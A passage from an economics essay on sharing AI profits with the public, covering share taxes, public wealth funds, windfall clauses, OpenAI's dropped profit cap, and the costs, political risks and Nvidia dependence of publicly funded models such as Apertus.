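| Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses, 2025 operating profit | $6.0 billion | $17 | $0.70 |
| Anthropic, at a loss in its latest quarter | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The cloud figures are before tax and include a lot of business unrelated to AI. To pay every American $1,000 a year from a tenth of profits, these companies would need to earn $3.4 trillion a year, nearly eleven times as much. Alaska's oil fund paid each resident $1,000 in 2025, but it holds over $100,000 per resident. For now, a dividend from AI would be too small to replace lost wages.

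Whether public ownership moves rent to the public depends on how the state gets its shares. A fund that buys shares in Anthropic at the market price pays the current owners for the profits investors already expect, so it moves no rent. It gains only if AI is more profitable than expected. Buying shares this way is still useful, because AI would probably do best for shareholders in the same future in which it does worst for workers. A fund that held a wide range of AI companies would insure against that future.

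To transfer existing rent to the public, the state has to take shares for less than they are worth. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman proposed taxing large companies 2.5 per cent of their market value each year, payable in shares, with the proceeds going to every adult. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would owe $37.5 billion a year, or about $110 per American. After ten years, the other owners' share of the company would have shrunk by 22 per cent. Investors would expect this and pay less for new shares, which would hurt Google less than a young company that still relies on outside money.

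OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026 in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, proposing a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI. It did not specify how the government and the companies would pay for the fund. Such a fund would also benefit the companies, because citizens who receive a dividend from AI profits have less reason to vote for measures that would reduce those profits.

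A government can also ask for shares in return for help. In August 2025 the United States turned $8.9 billion, mostly in grants it had awarded but not yet paid, into a stake of about 10 per cent in the chip maker Intel. Governments could also ask for shares in return for cheap loans for data centres or access to public land and power. The public would share in the gain from a project it had helped to pay for, and a company that disliked the terms could refuse the help. But a government that owns a tenth of a developer has a conflict of interest, because it earns more when the developer has few rivals and also decides whether to block the developer's mergers. Norway's oil fund avoids most of this conflict by owning small stakes in thousands of foreign companies.

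A windfall commitment is a company's advance promise to give away part of any extraordinary profit. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed one in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). In their illustration, a company gives nothing until its profit passes 0.1 per cent of world output, then 1 per cent of anything above that, rising to 50 per cent for profits beyond a tenth of world output. World output is about $120 trillion, so the first threshold is about $120 billion. Nvidia, with annual profit of $261 billion, would owe $1.4 billion, or 17 cents for each person in the world. Anthropic and OpenAI would owe nothing. The promise costs a company little today, so it might agree to one, but the commitment would matter only if AI profits grew to about ten times Nvidia's.

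Companies can abandon voluntary commitments to share their profits. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money in 2019, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap in its 2025 reorganisation, when returns that high had begun to look more plausible, and gave the non-profit an ordinary stake instead. Reliable profit-sharing would need a contract that outsiders could enforce in court, or a tax.

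### Duplication, politics and chips

Opponents of public AI say it repeats work companies have already paid for. At the scale of Apertus, this duplication costs little. If twenty countries each spent $15 million on such a model, the $300 million total would pay for less than three days of Anthropic's computing. If each wanted a frontier model at the $3.8 billion that the earlier extrapolation suggests, they would spend $76 billion, and most of the models would be much the same. Countries can avoid much of this waste by publishing everything. AI Singapore, for example, adapted Apertus and other models to Southeast Asian languages instead of training one from scratch.

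Others fear political control of public models. A minister who funds a model may want it to speak well of the government, and an official chatbot in every school would be a powerful propaganda tool. Governments can also put pressure on private developers, as President Trump did in July 2025 when he ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. Universities with their own budgets, as in Switzerland, are harder for politicians to pressure than a ministry, and published data and code let outsiders look for interference. Citizens would still be safer with several models to choose from, whoever owned them.

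Public bodies are also slow. JUPITER's builders chose its chips in 2023 and opened the machine in September 2025, and by then Nvidia was selling a newer generation. Apertus got its first major update after ten months, while a frontier model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks. Sharing a machine causes further delay. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers checking which websites had opted out sent so many requests that internet providers received alerts of a possible attack. If the providers had blocked the centre, its other scientists would have lost outside services too. Preparing the text for Apertus overloaded shared storage and disrupted other users' work. At its peak the training took 4,096 of Alps's 10,752 main chips, and Swissinfo reports a continuing debate about how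 much public computing the project should have.

Renting computing capacity, as India does, is faster than building it. Gahntz recommends that governments use their purchasing to support alternatives to the largest companies and attach conditions to whatever they spend on AI. For example, a government could require a gigafactory it funds to rent a fifth of its chips to small companies at a published price. Conditions like this give the public some control without officials having to run a data centre, as long as someone checks that the company complies.

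Public programmes still depend on Nvidia. Alps and JUPITER both run on its chips, as does most of India's pool. When the Swiss engineers traced unpredictable performance to a fault in Nvidia's driver software, they had to switch off the faulty feature, and they could not fully solve another problem until Nvidia updated the driver. SATW notes that Switzerland was lucky to buy its chips before the United States restricted their export. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited Swiss purchases. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before it took full effect, but a later president could reinstate it.

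Public purchases of compute also add to the profits they are meant to balance. If half of the EU's €20 billion for gigafactories went on Nvidia chips, Nvidia would make €7.5 billion in gross profit at a 75 per cent gross margin. Europe could buy some chips from AMD or newer designers, but their software is less mature, so progress would be slower at first. A large public buyer that committed to a second supplier for several years would also give other customers a better alternative to Nvidia. No public purchase so far has done this.
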